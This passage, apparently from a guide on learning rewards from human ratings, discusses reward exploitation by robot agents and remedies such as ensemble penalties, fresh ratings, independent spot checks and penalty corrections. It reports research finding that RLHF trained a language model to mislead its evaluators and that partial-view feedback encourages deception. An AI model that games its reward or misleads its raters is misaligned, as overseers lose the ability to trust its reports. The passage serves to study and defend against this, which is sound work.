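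Bakshi and Bose used the average of five networks' predictions minus one standard deviation as the reward. With 500 simulated comparisons, this raised the return on the drawer task under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With the human comparisons, the return rose only from 216 to 261, and the drawer opened in one of ten runs. Networks trained on the same labels make similar mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting the standard deviation can stop an agent from exploiting unfamiliar movements, but if every rater loves the high kick, all five networks will agree on a high reward for it and the penalty will be small.

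### Fresh ratings of the new policy

The reward network is least reliable on behaviour that nobody has rated, so a builder should collect new ratings as the policy changes. In the drawer experiment, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 simulated comparisons on episodes that the planner had produced. Under hard search, the return rose from 504 to 834. Adding the disagreement penalty raised it to 975, about the same as with 2,000 comparisons collected in advance.

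This was the most effective remedy tested, but the simulated labeller did not favour showy movement. Human raters who liked the kick in the first round will still like it in the fifth, so their new ratings will repeat the mistake. Their standards may also have changed by then, so each new batch still needs anchor clips.

### Spot checks by careful raters

Spot checks work best when the checkers are not the people who supplied the training ratings. Bakshi and Bose show why with a rule that uses 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans to decide how hard to search. If c is the share of pairs that the learned reward and a checker put in the same order, the estimated correlation between them is

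ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

For example, agreement on 75% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71. The planner searches less as ρ falls and stops when ρ reaches zero.

When the reward was learned from 500 simulated comparisons and the checker used true returns, the planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and on a second task. With the reward learned from human comparisons, the rule correctly blocked the search. But when the author who had supplied those comparisons also did the checking, the rule accepted the reward, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author as checker, it opened in all ten. It also opened in all ten after a correction for the pairs that the first author had called ties, so a shared bias was not the only cause. The rule also held the planner back on a task where searching helped.

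Careful raters should also see more than the original raters did. *RLHS* (2025) describes earlier research showing that feedback from people who see only part of a situation can encourage deception. For the runner, the careful raters could watch in slow motion, from a second camera angle, and for a few seconds past the end of the clip. They should concentrate on clips with the highest predicted returns, where exploited errors are most likely, and grade some random clips to estimate how often a fault occurs.

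*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) offers a way to check whether training has made failures more convincing. The study compared people's approval of a language model's answers, before and after training, with whether the answers were correct. It also measured how often people approved wrong answers, using only questions that both versions got wrong, and concluded that the training had taught the model to mislead its evaluators. For the runner, a builder could mix falls from the first and latest versions and ask raters to grade them. If the latest falls get higher grades but are just as bad by distance covered, the agent has learned to impress the raters.

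Before training, Luo and colleagues check for problems by sorting the original policy's clips by outcome and comparing each outcome's average score with the average score of the clips it could replace. On a block-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, stacks of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. For the drawer, they removed the fault by digitally returning the other objects in each video to their starting positions and rescoring it. This needed no new labels, but it works only because the instruction makes clear which objects should not matter.

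Once the builder has identified a fault and can detect it reliably, they can also subtract a penalty from the return of clips that show it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents an unwanted behaviour from becoming more common. In the example with showy failures at 2.5 and β = 1, subtracting 1.36 from their return would keep them at 10%. Both methods require someone to notice the fault first, and sorting the original policy's clips cannot reveal a trick the agent discovers only during training.
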